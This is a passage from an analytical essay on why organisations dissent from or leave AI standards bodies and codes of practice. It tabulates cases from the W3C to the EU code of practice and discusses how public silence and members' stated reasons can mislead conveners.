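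| EFF, W3C (2017) | Lost argument | Members rejected its proposed promise | Scope and procedure |
| Access Now, Partnership on AI (2020) | Others' conduct | It said member companies had not changed | Scope, lost argument and scarce staff time |
| Reporters Without Borders, EU code (2025) | Lost argument | The draft lacked the safeguards it wanted | Procedure and unequal resources |
| Civil society groups, EU code (2025) | Lost argument | They asked for specific risks to be mandatory | Procedure, because of the late changes |
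| Rightsholders, EU code (2025) | Unclear | They wanted stronger tools against copying | Lost argument and commercial interest |
| Meta, EU code (2025) | Unclear | It refused every chapter | Commercial interest and a real legal disagreement |
| xAI, EU code (2025) | Unclear | It refused the copyright and transparency chapters | Commercial interest and lost argument |
| JTC 21 project leaders (2025) | Procedure | They were in charge of the drafts themselves | Reluctance to lose control of the drafts |
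| Cohere, planned standards body (2026) | Commercial interest | Its larger rivals would write the rules | Unfair procedure, though it is an outside critic |
| Former members, NIST consortium (by 2026) | Unknown | Their names are missing from the list | Any of the six, or an administrative change |

Meta's reasons for not signing the code are not clearly commercial. Google also had reservations, but it signed. If the cost of compliance had been decisive, the two companies would probably have made the same choice. The code might have cost Meta more, or its lawyers might have seen a greater risk in signing, and Meta's public statement is consistent with either explanation.

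Dissent over a lost argument is easier to identify than other kinds, because the members left proposals that outsiders can compare with the final text. It may therefore not be the most common kind, even if outsiders find it most often.

Lack of resources is not the best explanation in any row, although it is probably the most common complaint about AI standards committees. An organisation that lacks the resources to take part will seldom resign publicly. It is more likely to miss a few meetings and let its membership lapse, or never to join.

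### What silence can mean

The public record is small, with only four announced departures in the table, from four different forums over ten years. All four involved advocacy groups. We can't infer from them how often each cause occurs, or whether companies leave for the same reasons.

Many members, like those who left NIST's consortium, leave without explaining why. The public cases will exaggerate how much anger there is if angry members are more likely to announce that they are leaving, and understate it if members who depend on a convener's goodwill leave quietly.

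Members may also choose their stated reasons for effect. A charity that lost an argument may prefer to complain about procedure, because a broken rule sounds worse than a defeat. A company may say that a clause threatens innovation when it is mainly worried about the cost. Hirschman later pointed out that protest can reward the people who take part in it as well as burden them. An advocacy group may win supporters by resigning loudly, so we shouldn't assume that it tried every quieter option first.

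When nobody objects, the members may agree with the text, they may be too tired to fight it, or the people most likely to object may be absent. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) found that most of the concerns raised about assurance, meaning the checking of AI systems and policies, came from companies rather than civil society. It tentatively suggests that funding cuts and empty seats have "hollowed out" civil society. If so, a convener who heard only from companies could easily conclude that civil society groups were satisfied.

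Attendance and comments help to distinguish these possibilities. Members who agree are likely to keep attending, commenting and voting in favour. Exhausted members are likely to have commented often on early drafts and rarely on later ones, while excluded groups are likely to have been missing from the start. A forum could publish attendance by type of member and ask everyone who leaves why they left. Some members would give tactical answers, but if most of the charities had stopped attending a year before the vote, it would be hard to present their silence as support.
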